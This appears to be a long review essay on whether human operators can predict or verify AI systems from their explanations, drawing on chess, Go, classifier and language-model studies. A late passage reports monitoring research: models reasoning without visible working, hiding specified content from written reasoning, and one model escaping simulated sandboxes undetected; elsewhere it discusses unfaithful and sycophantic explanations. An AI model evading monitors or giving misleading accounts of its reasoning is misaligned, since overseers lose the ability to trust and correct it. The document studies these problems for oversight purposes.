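The four grandmasters, who all hold or have held world championship titles, learned from examples. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts, without names or descriptions. According to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the players worked at home. They spent two hours solving puzzles, one hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and two hours solving new puzzles on the same concepts. A correct move counted as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong.

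AlphaZero's lines were faithful explanations in the sense that they came from the search that chose the move. But they showed only what AlphaZero predicted would happen, and the players had to work out the general idea themselves.

| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
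| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 52 (46%)** | **11** |

The published version lists the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 15, but the percentages in both versions fit 7 out of 16. Either way, the player solved just one more puzzle than before.

One concept involved provoking a small weakness and exploiting it much later. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn on h6 had left Black's king vulnerable. Several moves later, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. The grandmaster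 solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, and two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's lines.

The preprint also describes a case in which learning failed. A player found one of AlphaZero's pawn moves, g4, but rejected another, a4. Seeing AlphaZero's lines for some positions evidently did not persuade the player to accept its choices in others.

### How strong the evidence is

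All four players improved, but the numbers are small. After studying, players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of the average's uncertainty) of 0.12, which is too small to fit their own counts. Because players can gain or lose only whole puzzles, those counts and that average imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. It may still be more than chance, but this calculation treats the 13 results as independent, although they came from only four players.

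The players solved different puzzles before and after learning from AlphaZero, because they had to show that they could apply an idea to a new position. The researchers split the puzzles at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four per concept in each set, one set could easily be harder than the other.

A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's lines. The players may have improved because two hours of difficult puzzles warmed them up, or taught them that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players may simply have started looking for stranger moves, though they think experienced grandmasters are less prone to this. They call the experiment a proof of concept. They had compared the network student with one that learned from random positions, and doing the same with the grandmasters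 would have shown whether the chosen concepts mattered.

### Naming a move and then rejecting it

The players were asked to find the best move, not to predict AlphaZero's. According to the preprint, they sometimes named AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. This counted as a failure to solve the puzzle, but a player who thinks "AlphaZero would push the pawn here, but I don't trust it" has anticipated the program correctly and would have scored a point in a forward prediction test. A player could also solve a puzzle by calculation alone, without anticipating the program.

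A grandmaster can also have good reason to reject AlphaZero's move. One explained why he would turn down an AlphaZero move that led to a draw. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play the objectively best moves, while people can take advantage of an opponent who is weaker, tired or short of time. A player who needs a win might fully understand AlphaZero's drawing line and still avoid it.

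Naming a move is weaker evidence of anticipation than predicting it, though, because a grandmaster may mention several candidate moves without any view on which one AlphaZero would pick. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the players could anticipate the program, and they might have scored higher or lower on a prediction test.

An operator who predicts a superhuman AI by looking for the best choice has to be nearly as good as the AI. Making rougher predictions from the AI's general tendencies may be easier. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of its pieces than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A player who knew this could expect a sacrifice or a sudden switch to the other side of the board without seeing why it worked. Researchers could test this by asking players, for every puzzle, which move they would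 make and which move they expect from AlphaZero.

More interaction might help with both. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, whose replies would show them why it had rejected those moves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a language-model version of AlphaZero that would find out what a player already understands, then set puzzles and answer questions at that level. This is still a proposal, but it would be more like a debrief than an hour alone with the program's lines.

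### Learning from stronger players on a larger scale

A later experiment included the comparison group that the chess study lacked. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network in which each link gained or lost points. Always taking the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. Accepting three 50-point losses gave access to links worth 400 points each and raised the maximum to 2,650.

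The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned to accept the early losses. People in later generations chose a player from the generation before, watched and copied that player's moves, and then solved new networks on their own. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy. In nine of the 15 populations that began with machines, people in every later generation used it, although the machines played only in the first.

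Practice alone can't explain this difference, because people in the all-human populations also practised and watched others play. Like Schut and colleagues, Brinkmann and colleagues measured how often people's own moves matched the machines' moves and didn't ask people to predict what the machines would do. But between 30% and 50% of people in each later generation of the mixed populations also described the strategy in words. Anyone who understood that the machines accept losses early could probably have predicted many of their moves.

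However, the strategy was unusually easy to pass on. In pilot experiments, people couldn't learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre seems more like those strategies, since it pays off only several moves later and only if the pawn is on h6.

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, compared 749,190 moves by these players from before and after the release of such a program. The players' moves improved, especially early in the game, and matched the program's suggestions more often. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a natural experiment by Shin and others that supports the view that the program caused the improvement. Players with access to the new technology improved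 significantly, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not.

As professionals choose the program's moves more often, their own preferences become a better guide to what it will play. But some of this convergence has other causes. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that human moves matched a superhuman program's choices increasingly often over 300 years of games, with a steep increase from 2017.

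Top chess players show no comparable jump. Bilalić and colleagues analysed more than 11.6 million moves by leading players and their opponents between 1985 and 2021. Play improved over the period, but the best players got no clear extra benefit when neural-network programs arrived in the late 2010s. This is consistent with the grandmaster experiment. Chess players had already been training with stronger-than-human programs for over a decade, so they had less left to learn, and a few new ideas might not show up in an average over millions of moves.

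Copying an AI's style can also put people in positions they handle less well than the AI does. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed high, close to the level in a superhuman program's games. But human error rates still climb through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulate, while the programs' rates appear to stay low.

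## Predicting classifiers and language models from their explanations

The grandmasters saw from AlphaZero's lines what the program expected to happen, but had to work out why themselves. Explanations of other AI systems give reasons directly, as a list of the inputs that mattered most or as a few sentences of English. It is easy to test whether such reasons help people predict the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, because each prediction is either right or wrong. Language models now matter more to most operators, since anyone can ask one for an explanation and get a fluent answer in seconds.

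### Five ways to explain a classifier

Hase and Bansal ran what they describe as the first experiment to isolate the effect of explanations on how well people predict a model's output. They collected 2,166 responses from undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used census records to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were right a little over 80% of the time.

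In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and predicted the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Students worked with one of five methods at a time:

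- **LIME** makes many small changes to an input, records the outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. In one review, it gave "funny" a positive weight and "sucks" a negative one.
- **Anchor** finds a rule that nearly always leads to the same output, such as "the review contains the word *bittersweet*".
- **Prototype** shows the known example that the network treats as most similar to the input.
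- **Decision boundary** edits the input step by step until the output flips.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once students had explanations. The left and right pairs of columns group the same responses differently, and bold marks results with p below .05.

| Method | Census records | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
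|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3** | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

LIME helped with census records, but no method clearly helped on both tests with film reviews. One plausible reason is that every census record has the same fields, so learning how much education counts in one record helps with the next, whereas a word like "bittersweet" in one review may never come up again.

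Even the two positive results may not be due to the explanations. If explanations had no effect, about one of the 20 comparisons in the table would reach p < .05 by chance. No group repeated the tests without explanations, so part of any gain could come from seeing the same material twice. But most of the estimates have a margin of error of 8 to 12 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

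The prototype method seemed to help when students had the explanation beside the case they were predicting, but not in the forward test, where they had to remember what they had learned from other cases. Some students told the researchers that this was hard. An operator who flies the morning after a debrief must also rely on what they remember from other cases.

Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. These ratings did not predict whether the students then answered correctly. With census records, the composite explanations averaged 5.1, the second-highest rating, but improved accuracy by only a third of a point.

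In one of the failures, the network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but labelled the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" leads to a positive label. This may well be true, but it covers only reviews that contain the word, and the edit had removed it. After seeing explanations, only 7 of 13 students predicted the change. They needed to know what the positive label depended on, but Anchor's rule gave only a condition that was enough to produce it.

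### Precision and generality

A language model can explain its answers in sentences, which ought to cover new cases more easily than a list of weights. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* introduced two measures of how well such explanations do this. In its main example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim, that people there don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. This explanation is sensible, and a reader would expect GPT-4 to also answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered "no".

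Precision is the share of follow-up questions on which the reader's expectation matches the model's answer. It counts only questions that the explanation settles:

precision = matching predictions / questions the explanation settles

Generality measures how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins, ostriches and sparrows can fly. The explanation doesn't imply whether bats can fly or whether eagles eat fish, so those questions aren't counted. If the model says that sparrows can fly but penguins and ostriches can't, the reader has predicted one of three answers correctly, and the explanation's precision is one in three. The model is right about penguins and ostriches, but its explanation led the reader to expect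 the opposite answers.

One measure of similarity used to calculate generality is the share of meaningful words that two questions have in common. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" contain three such words between them (penguins, ostriches, fly) and share one, so their similarity is one third. Every pair here has that same similarity, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. An explanation that settled questions about many unrelated subjects would score close to 1.

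The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and paid people to judge what each explanation implied. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it justified its answer afterwards, while GPT-3.5's had a precision of about 77% either way. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

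A precision of around 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right and the researchers did not measure how often people would have predicted correctly without an explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the follow-up questions to suit each explanation, yet the explanations implied an answer to only 59% of them. Combining the two figures, the explanations led to a correct prediction on a little under half of the follow-up questions.

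People couldn't pick out the precise explanations by reading them. The correlation between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it was 0.02, while two people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.38. This agrees with what Hase and Bansal found about ratings. So training a model to write explanations people like, which is roughly what developers do when they train on human approval, may not make the model easier to anticipate.

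### More confidence and little more accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth in January 2026, supplied the missing comparison. They used StrategyQA again and asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The volunteers had to choose yes or no every time. They made 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question. Language models wrote some of the questions freely, while others changed the original question in one controlled way, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a fact.

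The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% without the explanation to 63.4% with it, which is about 14 more correct predictions in 700 and could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The largest gain in accuracy was six points, on questions with an added fact. On questions that reversed an assumption in the original, the volunteers did worse than a coin toss both without the explanation (36%) and with it (40%).

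One of these questions shows why. GPT-4 answered that you can't replace bowling pins with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars, because the Oscars have a different shape and weight and would probably get damaged. The follow-up asked whether you could if someone altered the Oscars to match the pins' size, shape and weight. The point about shape and weight suggests that GPT-4 will now answer "yes", but the point about damage suggests "no", and the explanation doesn't rank the two points.

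The volunteers' written reasons fit this pattern. Volunteers did best when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up question, and were unsure when the question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention. A few changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One volunteer read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would class police officers as dangerous.

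Hong and Roth also gave this kind of task to two language models acting as judges, which appeared to benefit from explanations far more than people did. GPT-3.5 gained about 30 points and GPT-4.1 about 15. But the judges, unlike the people, could decline to guess, and the researchers counted declining as a wrong answer. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on questions with an added fact when it was given GPT-4's step-by-step explanations.

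| Per 100 questions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge answered | 67 | 95 |
| Correct answers | 60 | 82 |
| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 89% | 86% |
| Expected score if a coin settled the rest | 77 | 84 |

The official gain here is about 22 points, although the judge's guesses became slightly less accurate. If coin tosses replaced the answers it declined to give, the gain would be about eight points. Across all of GPT-4's explanations, GPT-3.5 likewise guessed much more often, but its accuracy on the questions it answered never rose by more than seven points. The explanations did carry some information, since the judge answered many more questions with similar accuracy. But most of the difference between model judges and people may come from the rule about declining.

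The judges are also a poor substitute for people because, on the questions both had answered, their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would match 50%. The study is small, the model is now several years old, and the 28 students, most of whom use language models often, are not typical operators. Still, the study is the most direct evidence available on whether people can predict a language model from its own explanations, and the later studies that found larger benefits had no human participants.

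### What language models learn from each other's explanations

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), the same two researchers compared several kinds of explanation on one task. Three small open models read a passage and answered a question about it, or declined if the passage did not contain the answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The task used 1,204 pairs of questions.

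Software produced some of the explanations by altering parts of the passage, measuring how much the answer changed, and reporting the most influential sentence or word using a template. The model wrote the others, either as step-by-step reasoning before its answer or as a justification after it. The table shows how many percentage points each type added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

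| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

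A plain report of one sentence was three to five times as useful as the model's own justification. Most of the benefit disappeared when another language model rewrote the influential evidence as smoother prose. This supports showing the raw evidence next to any summary in a debriefing tool.

Step-by-step reasoning did best here, although it had no clear advantage over justifications given after the answer in either StrategyQA study. The difference is probably due to the task, since both questions here came from the same passage and reasoning about one could help with the other. In a published example, GPT-5-mini had to predict how a model would answer when asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning it saw nearly gave the answer away by pointing out that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would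 decline to answer.

The researchers checked how much of the benefit was specific to the model by using one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers and 18.2 on average when it predicted the other two models' answers. So roughly three quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent reader, and the rest came from information about Llama.

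Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with much stronger models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Most of the cases were short profiles, such as a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may resign, and the two profiles in a pair differed in at most two details. One dataset instead used a moral dilemma about a car that must hit one group of people or another. Five other language models predicted each tested model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first.

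Since a predictor that is already good has little room to improve, the researchers reported the share of the possible improvement that explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Every model's explanations improved accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. By this measure, a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of 10 out of a possible 30 points, or 33%.

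Mayne and colleagues then swapped each explanation for one by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were slightly better in every family. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. The researchers see the difference as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But the other model's explanations worked nearly as well, even though that model had no access to what determined the original answer. This is evidence that an explanation can help someone predict an AI without being faithful.

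That distinction matters when the AI departs from what a sensible system would do, because another model's explanation, or a reader's common sense, would then lead to a wrong prediction. Otherwise, an operator who only wants to know what the AI will do next may not care about it.

### How a fluent explanation goes wrong

Explanations help on average, but a minority do harm. In 6% to 15% of cases in Mayne and colleagues' study, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was highest for the weakest models, but it was still about 8% for GPT-5.2.

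In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on, and its explanation was that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, though anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to drive straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way.

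This explanation was probably unfaithful, because the sex of the victims changed the choice but the stated principle didn't mention it. The Anchor rule about "bittersweet" had a different fault. It could have described one decision accurately and still been no use for predicting the next, because it didn't cover the change. The two faults call for different responses in a debrief, since an operator can often see that an explanation doesn't cover some condition and ask about it, whereas nothing in GPT-5.2's wording revealed the problem.

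Models can also give different answers to the same question, and no explanation could predict this variation. Mayne and colleagues estimated that for one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve 78% of the possible improvement. Predictors given real explanations achieved 36%. Random variation therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between 36% and 100%, and the explanations account for the rest.

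Explanations were least useful for the moral dilemmas, where they gave 6% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for diabetes. The models seem mostly to have had trouble describing how they weighed the details that mattered to the task. The other datasets give little support to the idea that models have learned to hide certain motives. In predictions of income, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did.

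*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that a model's explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. It suggests that bias and the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among other things, could also produce coherent but misleading reasons. Models have a small advantage in explaining themselves, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view. It is still compatible with a weaker version, that most of an explanation is what any well-read observer would have guessed. The paper also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, so an operator who does this during a live task may see slightly different behaviour from the AI than usual.

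### Written reasoning and reasoning that stays hidden

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which readers may take as a record of how the model decided. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how the steps in this reasoning depend on each other. They took two models' reasoning on simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and checked whether a later sentence changed. They then showed 80 people with university degrees four earlier sentences and asked which one, if removed, would change the later one.

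Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Experience with AI made no difference. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader would naturally pick the one that gives the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began by saying what it should find first instead.

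The example also shows the limits of the test. Removing the sentence changed what the model wrote next, but it may not have changed the final answer, which is what an operator usually wants to predict. Levy and colleagues have good evidence that people misread how one step leads to another, but they didn't test whether reading the whole text helps people predict what the model will do.

Stronger models may also leave operators less to read. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, treats being able to understand an incident afterwards as part of oversight, and this is much of what a debrief is for. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor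 models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

When a model can't solve a problem without writing out its working, the text has to contain at least some of the steps that led to the answer. Once the model no longer needs to write them out, the text may be little more than commentary. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has not measured how often models do this without being told to.

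Teams can fall back on records of what a model did, but these also have gaps. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what software can reach, while a monitor had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. A debrief is easier because the team already knows that something went wrong and can look for it, but the AI's actions alone may not reveal why it happened.

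### Asking an AI to account for itself

Given this evidence, a team should treat an AI's answer to "why did you do that?" as a hypothesis and test it before anyone relies on it. Suppose an ambulance dispatch system sends vehicle 7 although vehicle 4 is closer, and explains that vehicle 4 was low on fuel. The dispatchers can change the record so that vehicle 4 has a full tank, write down which vehicle they expect the system to send, and run it again. If it keeps sending vehicle 7, fuel was not the deciding reason. They should run each changed case several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same input.

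If the team does this with a handful of changed cases, the share it predicts correctly is a rough measure of the explanation's precision, and much better evidence than whether the explanation made sense to everyone. People's ratings of explanations have not matched their usefulness in any of these studies, and the 28 volunteers became far more confident with hardly any improvement in accuracy. A debrief that ends once operators have no more questions could leave them more confident in a wrong mental model than they were before. Whether that leads to worse decisions depends on how they then use the AI's output.

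Asking "what would have made you choose vehicle 4?" is also likely to help the team more than asking "why vehicle 7?", because the volunteers predicted well when they had a criterion they could apply to the new case. The reply may be just as unfaithful, but it is specific enough to check with a single run.

ARCADE's language model has to explain the decisions of a different program, the flight software. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, explanations from other language models were nearly as good as a model's own, but those other models had given the same answer from the same information. ARCADE's model isn't similar to the flight software in this way, so the finding may not apply to it. The June comparison is another reason for ARCADE's model to quote log entries instead of paraphrasing them.

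It would also be worth testing operators the next day, without the explanation in front of them. In the language-model studies and the newer game experiments, whoever made the prediction could still read the explanation.

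## Explanations in AI-advised decisions

In many jobs the AI only recommends, and a person decides. The operator can see the AI's recommendation, so they don't have to predict it, but they do have to judge whether to accept it. An explanation is supposed to help them judge. If it only makes them more willing to agree, it will help when the AI is right and do harm when the AI is wrong.

### Ryseff's objection

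James Ryseff, a policy analyst at the research institution RAND, disputes a common belief in US defence research that operators need AI systems to explain their reasoning. In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), he writes that experiments have repeatedly shown that explanations make people more likely to defer to an AI without making the team more accurate.

One of his two reasons is that people assume others are telling the truth unless they notice signs of deception. An AI never shows the usual human signs, so once it has proved reliable, most people unconsciously take its explanation as proof that the answer is safe to accept.

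His other reason is that an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, but not how to reach the correct one. People who can work out the correct answer themselves don't need the explanation, and everyone else learns from it only that the AI seems to have been thorough.

This second argument leaves out people who can't find the answer themselves but can recognise it when they see it. Someone stuck on a crossword clue may see at once that a suggested word fits. An ambulance dispatcher may not think to check the fuel in vehicle 4, but if the AI gives that vehicle's low fuel as its reason for sending vehicle 7, she can look at the gauge. The strength of Ryseff's objection therefore depends on how many decisions are like these.

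### When people and the AI are equally good

In some early studies, people who saw an AI's explanations made better decisions than people working alone, which seemed to show that explanations worked. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better still by accepting every recommendation.

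In such a task, deference raises people's scores even if they can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose there are two possible answers and the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. If an explanation makes people *k* percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, their accuracy changes by

*k* × *p* − *k* × (1 − *p*) = *k*(2*p* − 1)

A 10-point rise in acceptance of the AI's advice adds 7.4 points to accuracy when the AI is right 87% of the time, but nothing when it is right half the time.

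Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

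The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which covered either the recommended answer alone or the two most likely answers. In an "adaptive" version, it covered the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted either influential words found with LIME or phrases an expert had picked. For the LSAT, they were short arguments prepared by an expert. People who scored above 90% on the reviews earned a bonus, which they couldn't get by accepting every recommendation.

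On all three tasks, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people alone or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time.

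These averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the reviews, the AI was right about five times as often as it was wrong, so a one-point gain when it was right could cancel a five-point loss when it was wrong.

The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but still didn't make the final answers significantly better. Doubting a recommendation only helps if the person then finds a better answer.

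The one exception to the harm was on book reviews that the AI got wrong, where people did 5% better with an explanation of the recommended answer than with the AI's confidence alone. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes led them to rely on it less. This fits Ryseff's view that people need to be able to judge the answer for themselves.

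The experiment supports his main claim well, though it was a demanding test of explanations because the comparison group could already see the AI's confidence, which helps people judge when to be careful.

### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The table gives the differences as *g*, which is in standard deviations, like *d* in the debriefing research.

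| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| – when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| – in decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| – in creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not significant) |

The AI usually helped people, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams gained when the people were better than the AI on their own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

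They illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI's help. When telling whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone.

Teams did not do significantly better or worse when the AI explained itself or showed its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to spend less effort on these features and more on dividing tasks between people and AI.

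This agrees with Ryseff that explanations don't make teams more accurate on average. However, the analysis compared experiments that differed in many other ways, and it combined explanations of every kind. If some kinds help and others do harm, the average effect could be close to zero.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues' *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), explanations helped people reject wrong advice. Across five studies with 731 people, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

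In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, much longer than checking whether the highlighted route crosses a wall.

The researchers then gave the same route in words, such as "left, left, up, right". People accepted more wrong answers with the written route than with the highlighted one, and about as many as with no explanation. Finally, they coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

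Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In another of the studies, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. An assumption that the AI is honest would not explain this, so Ryseff's first reason is at most a partial explanation. The written routes didn't increase overreliance, which is also evidence against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting.

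But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. The researchers designed every wrong answer to come with a visible mistake, whereas a real AI can give a sensible reason for a wrong answer.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation enables a team to beat both the person alone and the AI alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They listed 29 tests from earlier research. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and the team beat both in all five. In the other 24, the team beat both only three times, and in those cases a recommendation with the AI's confidence also worked.

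This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. A fairer test would have someone classify the explanations before the experiments.

The rule does explain why the form of an explanation matters less than whether people can use it to check the AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can accept the answer at once. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the critic may have hated everything else. The rule could also explain why Mercado and colleagues' displays succeeded, since people could check the displayed reasons against the mission.

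Many important decisions don't allow this kind of check. Nobody can verify at the time of the decision whether a released prisoner will reoffend, and a pilot may be unable to verify where an enemy will turn. Even a maze allows only a partial check, because an illegal route doesn't prove that the exit is wrong.

Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of calibrated reliance, which counts accepting any answer that turns out to be wrong as a mistake. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, the person should generally accept its advice, even though it will occasionally err. They would judge reliance by what the person could reasonably have expected beforehand. That is fairer to the operator, but measuring how often people accept wrong answers is still useful for testing whether an explanation helps them notice errors.

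### Deciding before seeing the advice

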